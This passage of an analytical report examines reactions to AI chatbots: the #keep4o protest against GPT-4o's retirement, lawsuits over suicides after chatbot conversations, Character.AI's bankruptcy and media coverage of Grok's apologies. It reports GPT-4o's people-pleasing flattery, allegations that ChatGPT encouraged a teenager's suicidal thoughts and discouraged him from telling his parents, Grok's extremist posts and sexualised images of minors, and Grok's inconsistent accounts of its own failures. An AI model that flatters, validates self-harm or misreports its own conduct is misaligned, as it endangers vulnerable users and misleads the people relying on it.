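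Lai also examined why grief turned into protest about rights, using a computer to search the posts for words about losing a choice and for words about matters such as consent or users' rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Grief and betrayal showed no such link. Lai suggests that people resist a change more when they feel someone has forced it on them, a response psychologists call reactance.

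This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nearly all of the difference comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also used rights language. Rights language appeared in 14.6% of the 41 posts that described a lost choice in milder terms, the same rate as in the rest. Some accounts posted several times, so the posts may not be independent. People who write about being forced are also likely to write about choice and consent, whatever made them angry. Lai treats the result as an association and the threshold as only suggestive.

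Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, the largest group (15%) was mainly about OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company. Almost as many were about experiences with GPT-4o. Only 2% discussed alternatives, such as moving to another company's chatbot.

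About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Among these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could give two reasons. The table lists the demands Wu found in the 27,560 posts that made any.

| Demand | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should disclose and explain changes, and answer for them | 46% |
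| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop routing and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model, for example by releasing it for independent use | 4% |
| Pay compensation or offer other redress | 1% |

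Demands for accountability slightly outnumbered demands for the model. This is consistent with users blaming the company, but it may also reflect who was still posting after months of campaigning. The 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each. People who used #keep4o generally supported keeping the model, so those who disliked GPT-4o or quietly got used to its successor would rarely appear in the data.

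The classification also needs more checking. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, did the main coding. Wu has tested the coding of reasons on 200 posts, against other AI models and one human researcher. For the six main reasons, agreement between that researcher and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wu has not yet tested the coding of themes and demands this way, so small differences between rows of the table mean little.

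### Attachment and the acceptance of rules

Users' attachment to a model may make it harder to change the model, even when there are good reasons to. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, most of them on X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, and the English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of the platform. Naito attributes the gap to culture, citing research that East Asians tend to define themselves more through relationships. The two groups may also have differed in age or in how they used ChatGPT, and the study did not adjust for either.

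Naito infers from these reactions that developers and regulators have only a limited time to change a model's behaviour. Once enough people are attached to the model, even a safety update can feel like losing a companion, and the company may keep an older model running to avoid a backlash. Naito recommends making changes gradually, with both models available for a short period, and measuring attachment before it becomes a problem.

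No one in the study was asked about regulation, so its findings are not direct evidence that attached users would oppose regulation. Later events only partly support that inference. Protest reversed the August removal but did not stop the routing or the retirement. Users' attachment seems to have kept GPT-4o available for six more months, in a restricted form.

Wu's results suggest that the protesters favored some kinds of rules and opposed others. In about a fifth of the posts with demands, users opposed routing and similar interventions, some of which OpenAI had introduced for safety. But in nearly half, they wanted the company to disclose and explain what it was doing, and in others they asked for proper notice. These users might support a regulator that required advance notice of model changes, but probably not one that required emotional conversations to go to a stricter model.

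### Were the newer models colder?

Protesters often called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this complaint by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Each model went through every script five times, for 2,100 replies in total. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, in light of the earlier messages.

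| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |

Empathy, measured as recognising and validating the user's feelings, did not fall, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Crisis detection, measured as recognising danger and responding suitably, improved significantly. Advice safety got significantly worse because the newer models more often gave advice that should come from a professional. Reliability, which covered factual accuracy and suitable referrals, also declined.

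Some of the worst moments don't show in the overall averages. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis detection averaged 3.6 at the second and third messages, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retired person gradually comes to depend on the chatbot. By the eighth message, GPT-4o's score had dropped from 10 to 4, while GPT-5-mini's had barely changed. GPT-4o did better with a user who had panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety compared with GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

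Keeman and Keeman conclude that the protesters had misdiagnosed the change. The study's results count against the claim that newer models stopped acknowledging people's feelings. They are much weaker evidence about warmth, partly because the instructions given to all three models included "Be warm", which could easily hide a difference in their usual manner. The protesters were also mostly comparing GPT-4o with the full-sized GPT-5 and its successors, which the study did not include.

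The scoring is also open to doubt, because the AI judge was a product of the first author's company and no human clinicians had rated the replies for comparison. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge both points, and cite research showing that an apologetic tone can sway AI judges. Every model averaged close to 9 out of 10 for empathy, so the scale also left little room to distinguish a good reply from one that somebody would remember for months.

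OpenAI's actions suggest that the users had noticed a real difference. It promised a warmer GPT-5 within days of the launch and was still adjusting the personality of GPT-5.2 in January 2026. A model can validate feelings reliably and still be duller to talk to. It may joke less or sound more impersonal without scoring lower on a clinical measure of empathy.

Another explanation, from Keeman and Keeman, is that GPT-4o was less consistent. People remember the high points of an experience, so a few very perceptive replies could outweigh many ordinary ones, and users in a crisis might not notice the replies that missed the crisis. GPT-4o did vary far more than GPT-5-mini at detecting crises. But it varied only slightly more in empathy, and o4-mini, which varied even more than GPT-4o, did not win a comparable following. Keeman and Keeman reply that o4-mini was mainly a tool for developers, but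 it was also available in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o.

### Real value or successful flattery

One argument for taking the praise seriously is that users knew best whether a conversation had calmed them down or helped them finish a chapter, and many had used the model for months. OpenAI accepted some of this when it restored GPT-4o, citing people who needed more time to move their creative work and who preferred the model's warmth. Casey Fiesler, a professor quoted by Willison, thought ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but she also pointed out that people who already relied on it could suffer if that help disappeared without warning. On this view, a company that encourages people to rely on a product owes them some care when it takes the product away, even if the replacement scores better.

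Sceptics reply that users would praise a model that flatters them. The April update is good evidence for this, because users liked a version that OpenAI withdrew within days as a possible danger to some of them. The version that remained was also known for a "people-pleasing communication style", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online that found dozens where the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. Such users might well describe the chatbot as the only one who understood them.

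The sceptics can also point out that in August OpenAI put GPT-4o back on sale because customers asked, just after admitting that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion. It introduced the routing only weeks later. In the meantime, praise from people the model had helped, or merely pleased, kept it available to others it might harm.

Neither side's account fits every user. Someone who used GPT-4o to plot a novel was not necessarily a victim of flattery. The clinical comparison of three models also doesn't support calling GPT-4o simply unsafe. It was the most cautious of the three about giving advice, and when one scripted user tried guilt and emotional pressure, it kept reminding the user that it was an AI for longer than the others did.

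Thumbs-up ratings and petitions are a reasonable guide to a model's manner but a poor guide to its safety. Users can tell whether a reply comforted them, much as the raters in the compassion experiments could tell which message they preferred, but they can't easily tell whether it should have challenged them. A person in danger may never learn that the chatbot failed to notice. Finding out whether GPT-4o did its regular users more good than harm would require following them for months, ideally after randomly assigning some of them to a different model.

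Platformer's columnist argues that companies should give people at least several months' notice before removing a model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That exception is hard to apply to a chatbot that sometimes fails a suicidal teenager. The harm is not catastrophic in the sense that an attack on a power grid is, but few people would want the chatbot to stay online for months so that others could say goodbye. OpenAI's compromise was routing, which annoyed many of the people it was meant to protect.

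## Deaths after chatbot conversations and the demand for rules

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it already faced lawsuits over the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT. The best known was brought by the parents of Adam Raine. An earlier suit against another company concerned Sewell Setzer III, who had talked to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where people create and talk to characters. Both teenagers died by suicide. News reports often blamed the chatbot, but the families sued the companies over how they had designed and sold their chatbots.

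### What the families alleged and how the companies answered

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024. He had talked to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the platform. She claimed that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. She treated the chatbot as a dangerous product and the company as its maker, with legal claims that included strict product liability and negligence.

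Air Canada had denied responsibility for what its chatbot said. Character Technologies instead argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbot's output. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that this argument failed, and that the court did not accept that the output was "speech" at all. This was an early ruling, and the case never reached a jury because the two sides agreed a confidential settlement in January 2026. The settlement did not determine fault, so no court will now rule on whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

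Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their main allegations, as summarised in the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, include that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. The complaint, quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *The Dark Side of AI*, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block dangerous conversations and already used it on requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In the terms of the Path Model of Blame, the Raines are arguing that OpenAI had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm.

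OpenAI answered in court that Raine had got round its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this "disturbing" and accused the company of blaming Raine for using the chatbot as its designers intended, according to the blog post *Objection ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide*. In the mock-jury study, participants shifted some of the AI's fault to victims. Here the company itself is asking a court to consider the victim's conduct. A safeguard that a 16-year-old could get round may not have been reasonable protection, even though no company can prevent every misuse of its product.

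The Raines' suit is now one of many. Seven more followed in November 2025, four about suicides and three about delusions. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which one San Francisco court will handle together. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, including the Raines, says in *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* that all of the cases arise from GPT-4o.

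Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In early August the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Swift thinks the litigation could go on for years.

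### The chatbot in the headline, the company in the complaint

Kevin Roose, who had written about Sydney, also covered Setzer's death for The New York Times. One version of the headline read, "Can a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" *Lawsuits Allege AI Chatbots to Blame for User Suicides, Psychosis* (Burg, 2026) also treated the chatbot as the possible culprit. It began by noting that a person who leads someone to suicide could face felony charges, then asked what happens if "it's an AI chatbot that's responsible".

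Other headlines mention both the chatbot and the company. The headline of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) continues, "Now, her mother is suing OpenAI," which makes the chatbot the confidant and the company the defendant. The mother's allegation, given in the summary under the headline, is about the chatbot's design.

Legal documents also switch between blaming the chatbot and blaming the company. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against Character Technologies states that "Character.AI encourages suicide", along with self-injury and isolation. Character.AI is the product's name and also what most people call the company, so the accusation covers both. The complaint then turns to business choices, quoting the company's marketing line that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". A parent quoted by Tech Justice Law (2026) did not mention the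 chatbot, complaining that "OpenAI is allowed to talk to children" and that "I can no longer talk to mine".

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, measured how common each kind of account is. They searched Google News for reports of a specific person whose mental health crisis came after using a chatbot, and found 71 articles about 36 cases. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, mostly in American outlets. Two people read each article and recorded, among other things, what it presented as the main cause.

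Of the 61 articles with an entry for who or what was to blame for the harm, 45 (74%) mainly blamed the AI system's behaviour and only 8 (13%) mainly blamed the company or its design choices. Two blamed a failure of regulation or of the platform, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Yet 51 of 60 articles included calls for regulation, and 42 of the 45 with an entry for legal action mentioned lawsuits.

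Coverage that named the chatbot as the cause therefore still discussed companies and their regulation. An article can report without contradiction that a chatbot's replies pushed someone towards suicide and that its maker deserves the blame, since causing a death is different from being to blame for it. The study can't show whether readers made this distinction. Several articles often covered the same case, so a few prominent lawsuits may also explain much of the pattern.

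Fewer articles overstated the evidence for causation than Chung and colleagues had expected. The most common term was "alleged", in 33 of 61 articles, and only 5 used "caused". But just 4 of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation for what had happened. Over half relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on police or medical documents. Three-quarters gave no crisis resources, such as 988, the US helpline for calls and texts.

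In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) reject the excuse that none of a company's employees wrote the words in the chat log. They compare chatting with a chatbot to reading a novel or playing a video game. Users mostly know that the character isn't real, but they join in the make-believe, and the emotions it stirs up can move them to act. In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide, and people then reported a rise in suicides among young men.

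Goethe controlled every sentence of his novel, but he couldn't see who was reading it or change the copies they had bought. An AI company has less control over each sentence its chatbot writes, but it can monitor conversations and update the product after release. It also chooses the chatbot's initial personality and can put some topics off-limits. Voinea and colleagues conclude that this control is enough to make companies morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even if they can't foresee a particular reply. That conclusion mostly closes the responsibility gap that Matthias described, but it doesn't establish how much responsibility the company bears, because users help to write the fiction.

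Character.AI put a warning, in the box where users type, that "everything Characters say is made up". If the comparison with fiction is right, the warning offers limited protection, since most users already know this and are moved anyway.

### Whom the public holds responsible

*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports a survey of 1,454 Canadians from 28 November to 7 December 2025, weighted by age, gender and province. When AI chatbots harm young people, 56% of respondents held AI companies primarily responsible, 12% parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% government.

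These figures add up to 85%, so some respondents presumably gave another answer or none. The survey shows that people blame companies more than parents. The brief does not mention the chatbot itself as a possible answer, so the survey does not show whether people would have blamed it if given the option. The result is close to YouGov's finding that 54% would blame the company using a chatbot for wrong information, although a wrong fare and a young person's suicide are very different harms.

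The Centre calls the 56% an "unambiguous democratic mandate" for mandatory corporate obligations. This is too strong, because people can think a company is responsible without supporting a particular law. The questions about rules are better evidence. Asked how chatbots should interact with young people, 69% supported stricter rules and 6% wanted looser ones. About 80% supported limits on data collection, which were among the most popular specific measures, and 60% supported independent oversight. Only 46% wanted special chatbot platforms for young people.

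DOAR (2026), a litigation consultancy, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service across all 50 US states. Two-thirds thought a company should be held responsible if its chatbot had played a part in someone's suicide. More than three-quarters supported safeguards such as giving out hotline information or passing worrying conversations to human reviewers.

DOAR's announcement paraphrases the question and rounds the results. As paraphrased, the question also assumes that the chatbot played a role, which a family would have to prove at trial. Someone could agree and still assign a large share of the responsibility to the victim or the parents, as many mock jurors did in other cases. DOAR sells trial advice, so it gains from interest in these lawsuits, though it could presumably work for either side.

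Older respondents were more likely to hold the companies responsible, and people who used AI regularly or knew it well were less likely to. Younger people tend to use AI more, so these two patterns may partly overlap. If familiarity makes people more lenient, public demands for corporate responsibility could soften as chatbots become more common. But people who know AI well may instead have liked the technology from the start.

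### Parental controls and limits on under-18s

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about users in crisis. The company said it planned to refine how ChatGPT blocks content and make emergency services easier to reach, and that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse". A week later, in the post that announced the rerouting of distressed users, OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month. Parents could then link their account to a teenager's, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI introduced the controls at the end of September 2025.

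The timing makes it likely that the suit, or news coverage of it, affected when OpenAI announced these plans. The timing is weaker evidence that the suit caused the changes, because companies don't usually design such features in a few days, and OpenAI may already have been working on some of them.

Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) treats OpenAI's response as a product of demands for liability and objects to it. It complains that OpenAI had announced plans to "spy on user conversations" and report them to the police. OpenAI had in fact limited police referrals to threats against other people, excluding self-harm for privacy reasons. The broader objection still has some merit, because a company that fears being sued over a missed warning has a reason to read more of its users' conversations. In her DOAR study, Ellen Brickman found that respondents also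 recognised the tension between safeguards and privacy.

Character.AI went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, citing news reports and regulators' questions about how such conversations affect teenagers. Outside pressure is therefore a documented cause of the change. The timing doesn't show how much the lawsuit by Setzer's mother contributed, because she had sued a year earlier and several other families had sued since.

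The platform later added age verification and new content filters. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* attributes the platform's changes to poor finances and increased regulation. One user complained that a replacement model felt "lobotomized" and generic, much as GPT-4o's admirers had complained about its successors. Because this complaint was about a change of model, and the company was also adding advertisements at the time, some of the apparent backlash against safety rules may have been anger about cost-cutting.

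### Bills and lawsuits by the states

American state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The report describes the legislation as a response to growing use, citing a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. It also mentions journalism and research that had begun to reveal delusions, emotional dependence and suicides among users.

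Miers and Yeh give the deaths a larger role in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, writing that "a small number of tragic stories" spurred lawmakers to act. Both explanations are plausible, and the bills may well have had different causes in different states. The national totals show only that the laws came after the deaths. Linking the Setzer or Raine case to a particular law would require more specific evidence, such as a sponsor's statement or the findings written into the bill.

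State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, Florida's in June 2026 and those of eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so the complaints are more like one judgment that eight states adopted than eight independent judgments.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. People in the compassion experiments rated the emotional warmth of a chatbot's replies highly, but the states object to a similar quality because they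 see it as a way to keep people talking.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or finds a buyer. Egypt Independent republished CNN's report under the headline *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). "Following" means only that the bankruptcy came after the lawsuits, but many readers will take it to mean that the lawsuits ruined the company.

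Character.AI named litigation and regulation as one cause of its bankruptcy. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court, it attributed its shortage of cash to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". That quotation comes from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which also repeats the financial details that 404 Media found in a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams.

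Those details suggest that the business would have been in trouble anyway. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing (about $7 million a month) and $19.7 million on pay and benefits (about $2.5 million a month). Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even without legal bills it would have lost at least $4 million a month on average. Computing had cost more in earlier years, at $13.8 million a month in 2024. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times", which includes the period before Setzer's mother sued.

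By August it was actually losing $8–9 million a month. Revenue well below its peak could explain the difference, so these figures don't show how much legal costs added. The lawsuits may also have harmed the company in ways that don't appear in its accounts. Jason Koebler of 404 Media points out that other AI companies have similar costs but keep raising money from investors, or can pay for AI with advertising revenue. Character.AI had tried to raise a few hundred million dollars well before the bankruptcy, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Investors might have stayed away because the company was accused of contributing to children's deaths, but none has publicly said so.

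Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general notified the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", including age checks. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that this was a warning to possible buyers rather than a formal objection. The platform had more than 20 million monthly users, and a buyer might want their private conversations.

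The auction ended in early December. A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, its brand and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes the new owner as committed to the platform's safety standards. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer was only a few weeks old and that the court would consider the deals on 7 and 8 December.

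### Doubts about blaming the chatbot or its maker

Some observers regard the attempts to blame AI companies as "a moral panic based on shaky evidence", a phrase Voinea and colleagues quote from Roose. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that commentators and lawyers should be wary of declaring that a chatbot caused a suicide, because psychiatrists with decades of experience often can't predict or prevent suicide even among their own patients.

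The caution is sensible, but it's possible to find out what contributed to an event without being able to predict it. Doctors can't predict which smokers will develop lung cancer, but they know that smoking causes it from comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. The public evidence on chatbots and suicide, by contrast, consists mostly of individual cases. A chat log shows in unusual detail what the chatbot wrote, but it leaves out most of the rest of the person's life.

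In *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, Miers (2026) argues that press coverage concentrates on the conversations and neglects the warning signs that came before them. Raine, for example, had reportedly sought help before he turned to ChatGPT. On this view, people should also ask why the adults around these teenagers had not noticed the signs or been able to respond. Few articles mentioned other explanations, which supports the criticism of the press.

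The argument doesn't necessarily help OpenAI, though. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them. If a court finds this true, the chatbot was part of the reason adults did not step in, and their absence can't count as a separate cause. Earlier warning signs could also strengthen a case against a company, since a product used by millions of teenagers will have some users who are already in difficulty.

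Another objection is that rules made in response to deaths could hurt people whom chatbots help. About one in six American adults use chatbots for information about mental health, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF, cited in Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health*. Many have few alternatives. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI in a crisis, points to a shortage of human care. In *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, Stokel-Walker (2025) reports that demand for mental health services in Britain has risen by 21% since 2016, and asks what would happen to users if the chatbots were turned off.

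Miers and Yeh think chatbots offer benefits to people who are unwell but not in crisis, and that making companies liable would leave the chatbots less able to help these people. A company worried about being sued might program its chatbot to recite a hotline number and end the conversation. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* warns that this can frustrate people who already know about hotlines and wanted something else, and may even make their distress worse.

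There is some evidence of the behaviour they fear. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a study in which a chatbot encouraged further conversation less often when people had disclosed a greater risk of suicide. The study did not examine whether fear of lawsuits was the reason. The opposite failure is also well documented. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites research in which chatbots frequently failed to respond properly to teenagers' emergencies, or gave replies that could make symptoms worse. Reducing liability might encourage warmer conversations, but it would also weaken one of the main reasons companies have to look for dangerous ones.

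A sensible rule would discourage both mistakes. Regulators can easily check whether a chatbot displays a hotline number, but it is much harder to check whether it handled a long conversation well, so laws may end up requiring what is easy to verify.

It is also hard to tell how common these deaths are. Chung and colleagues stress that their percentages describe news coverage, not the risk to users, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations without coming to harm. Suicides made up 35 of the 61 outcomes they could classify, which probably reflects what journalists and lawyers pay attention to. Every Character.AI article in their collection was about a minor, but that doesn't mean the platform harmed only minors. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 185 reports, but more reports alone can't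 establish a rate.

The error could go in either direction. Half of American adults use chatbots, so many people who die by suicide will have used one recently, even if it had no effect on them. Some of their families will find the conversations and suspect a link. Other families will never look, or will choose not to speak to a journalist. One of the Canadian proposals would help by requiring developers to report serious harms to a regulator and to give approved researchers access to anonymised conversations. The researchers could then compare users who came to harm with similar users who did not.

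## Grok's apologies and the way news reports describe chatbots

News reports of suicides often presented the chatbot as the culprit. Reports about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, also presented it as the company's spokesperson. In July 2025 xAI apologised for extremist posts by Grok, and a headline attributed the apology to the chatbot. In January 2026 Grok generated an apology at a user's request, and many outlets reported it as news while xAI was not answering questions.

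### The company's apology

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the posts to a change xAI had made the previous weekend to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its replies. The new instruction allowed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them. xAI withdrew the instruction the same day as the posts, started removing posts and announced a block on hate speech.

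Four days later xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior" and gave a fuller, somewhat different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'*, the company blamed a software update on the night of 7 July that brought outdated instructions back into use. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. The company then removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

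Willison (2025) quotes the instructions that xAI identified as the cause, including a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and a direction to reply "just like a human". Somebody wrote those instructions for Grok, so even the explanation about a faulty update traces the problem to the company.

Poland complained to the European Commission about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative. Even so, the US Department of Defense added Grok to its platform for AI agents in December 2025.

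NBC News headlined its story on the apology "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". The media critic Parker Molloy objected in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* that xAI had written the statement, and proposed the headline "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise". She was right about the author, but the mistake was easy to make because xAI published the statement on the @grok account, which also carries the chatbot's own replies. On 8 July, xAI had apparently used the same account to post "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok".

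### The apology on request

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the total at around 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January. About 23,000 of these probably showed minors.

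One user then asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces the result, a short letter of regret signed "Grok", which included a statement that xAI was reviewing the matter. Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one. A reporter could have presented either text as Grok's position.

Grok's reply to another user on 2 January read, in part, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Reuters based a headline on this reply, beginning "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images". The article, as Deccan Herald published it, repeatedly used "Grok said" and reported that Reuters had emailed xAI for comment and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". The Daily Beast got the same reply and identified it as automatic.

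Reporters could have been unsure who "we" meant in Grok's promise of an urgent fix, since the same account had carried a real company statement in July. But what a chatbot says about its own failures is poor evidence. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) describes an earlier case in which X briefly suspended Grok's account. When users asked why, Grok gave inconsistent explanations. Musk then posted that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". The promise may have been true, but Grok's post gave reporters no good reason to believe it.

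Outlets handled the post in quite different ways:

- CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had "acknowledged" the lapses and called this an "admission".
- Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, published by DW, went further and wrote that Grok "is searching for solutions".
- The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* credited the company with an admission, although the company's media team had sent only the automatic reply.
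- Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that xAI had not responded and that the chatbot had "generated a post".

Bloomberg Law's version is the most accurate of these. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) used both kinds of wording within a few lines, first saying that Grok had "admitted" generating the images, then explaining that the apology came from a user's request and not from xAI. User Mag lists The Hill, Newsweek, The Guardian and Yahoo News among other outlets that quoted Grok as apologising.

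Officials seem to have understood that companies, not the chatbot, were responsible. India's IT minister gave xAI 72 hours to report how it would stop the spread of obscene and illegal material. US Senator Mark Kelly blamed "big tech companies" for putting profit first. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the French government had "accused Grok", but France also flagged the matter as a possible breach of EU digital law, for which a chatbot can't be held responsible. According to the OECD entry, the images were restricted only after widespread harm and a public outcry. This sequence suggests that pressure worked, but not whether India's deadline, angry users or bad publicity made the difference.

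### One event, three headlines

A headline has room to name one or two actors, so the choice of subject determines who is left out. Newsweek's headline began "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes". The table gives three possible headlines for the same story.

| Headline | Actor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok apologises for sexualised images of children | The chatbot | A user requested the apology, and xAI had not made one |
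| xAI won't explain why its chatbot made sexualised images of children | The company | Users requested the images |
| X users get chatbot to make sexualised images of children | The users | xAI built the tool and let it post the results |

Only the first headline is misleading, since it suggests that somebody had taken responsibility. The other two are accurate but place the blame on different people. The headline about the company is the most useful to a reader who wants to know why the images were possible and whether anybody is stopping them. The headline about users is fair to people who think that requesting such an image is seriously wrong, but xAI would probably prefer it to the one about the company.

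If reporters stop making the chatbot the subject of a sentence, they won't necessarily put the company in its place. When mock jurors could no longer assign fault to an AI, they shifted some of its share to users and victims, and reporters could do something similar. In Bloomberg Law's headline, Grok made the images and users tested the guardrails, with no mention of xAI. In the CBS headline, the chatbot was "allowing" users to create the images, a verb that would fit the company better.

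### The case against human-like wording

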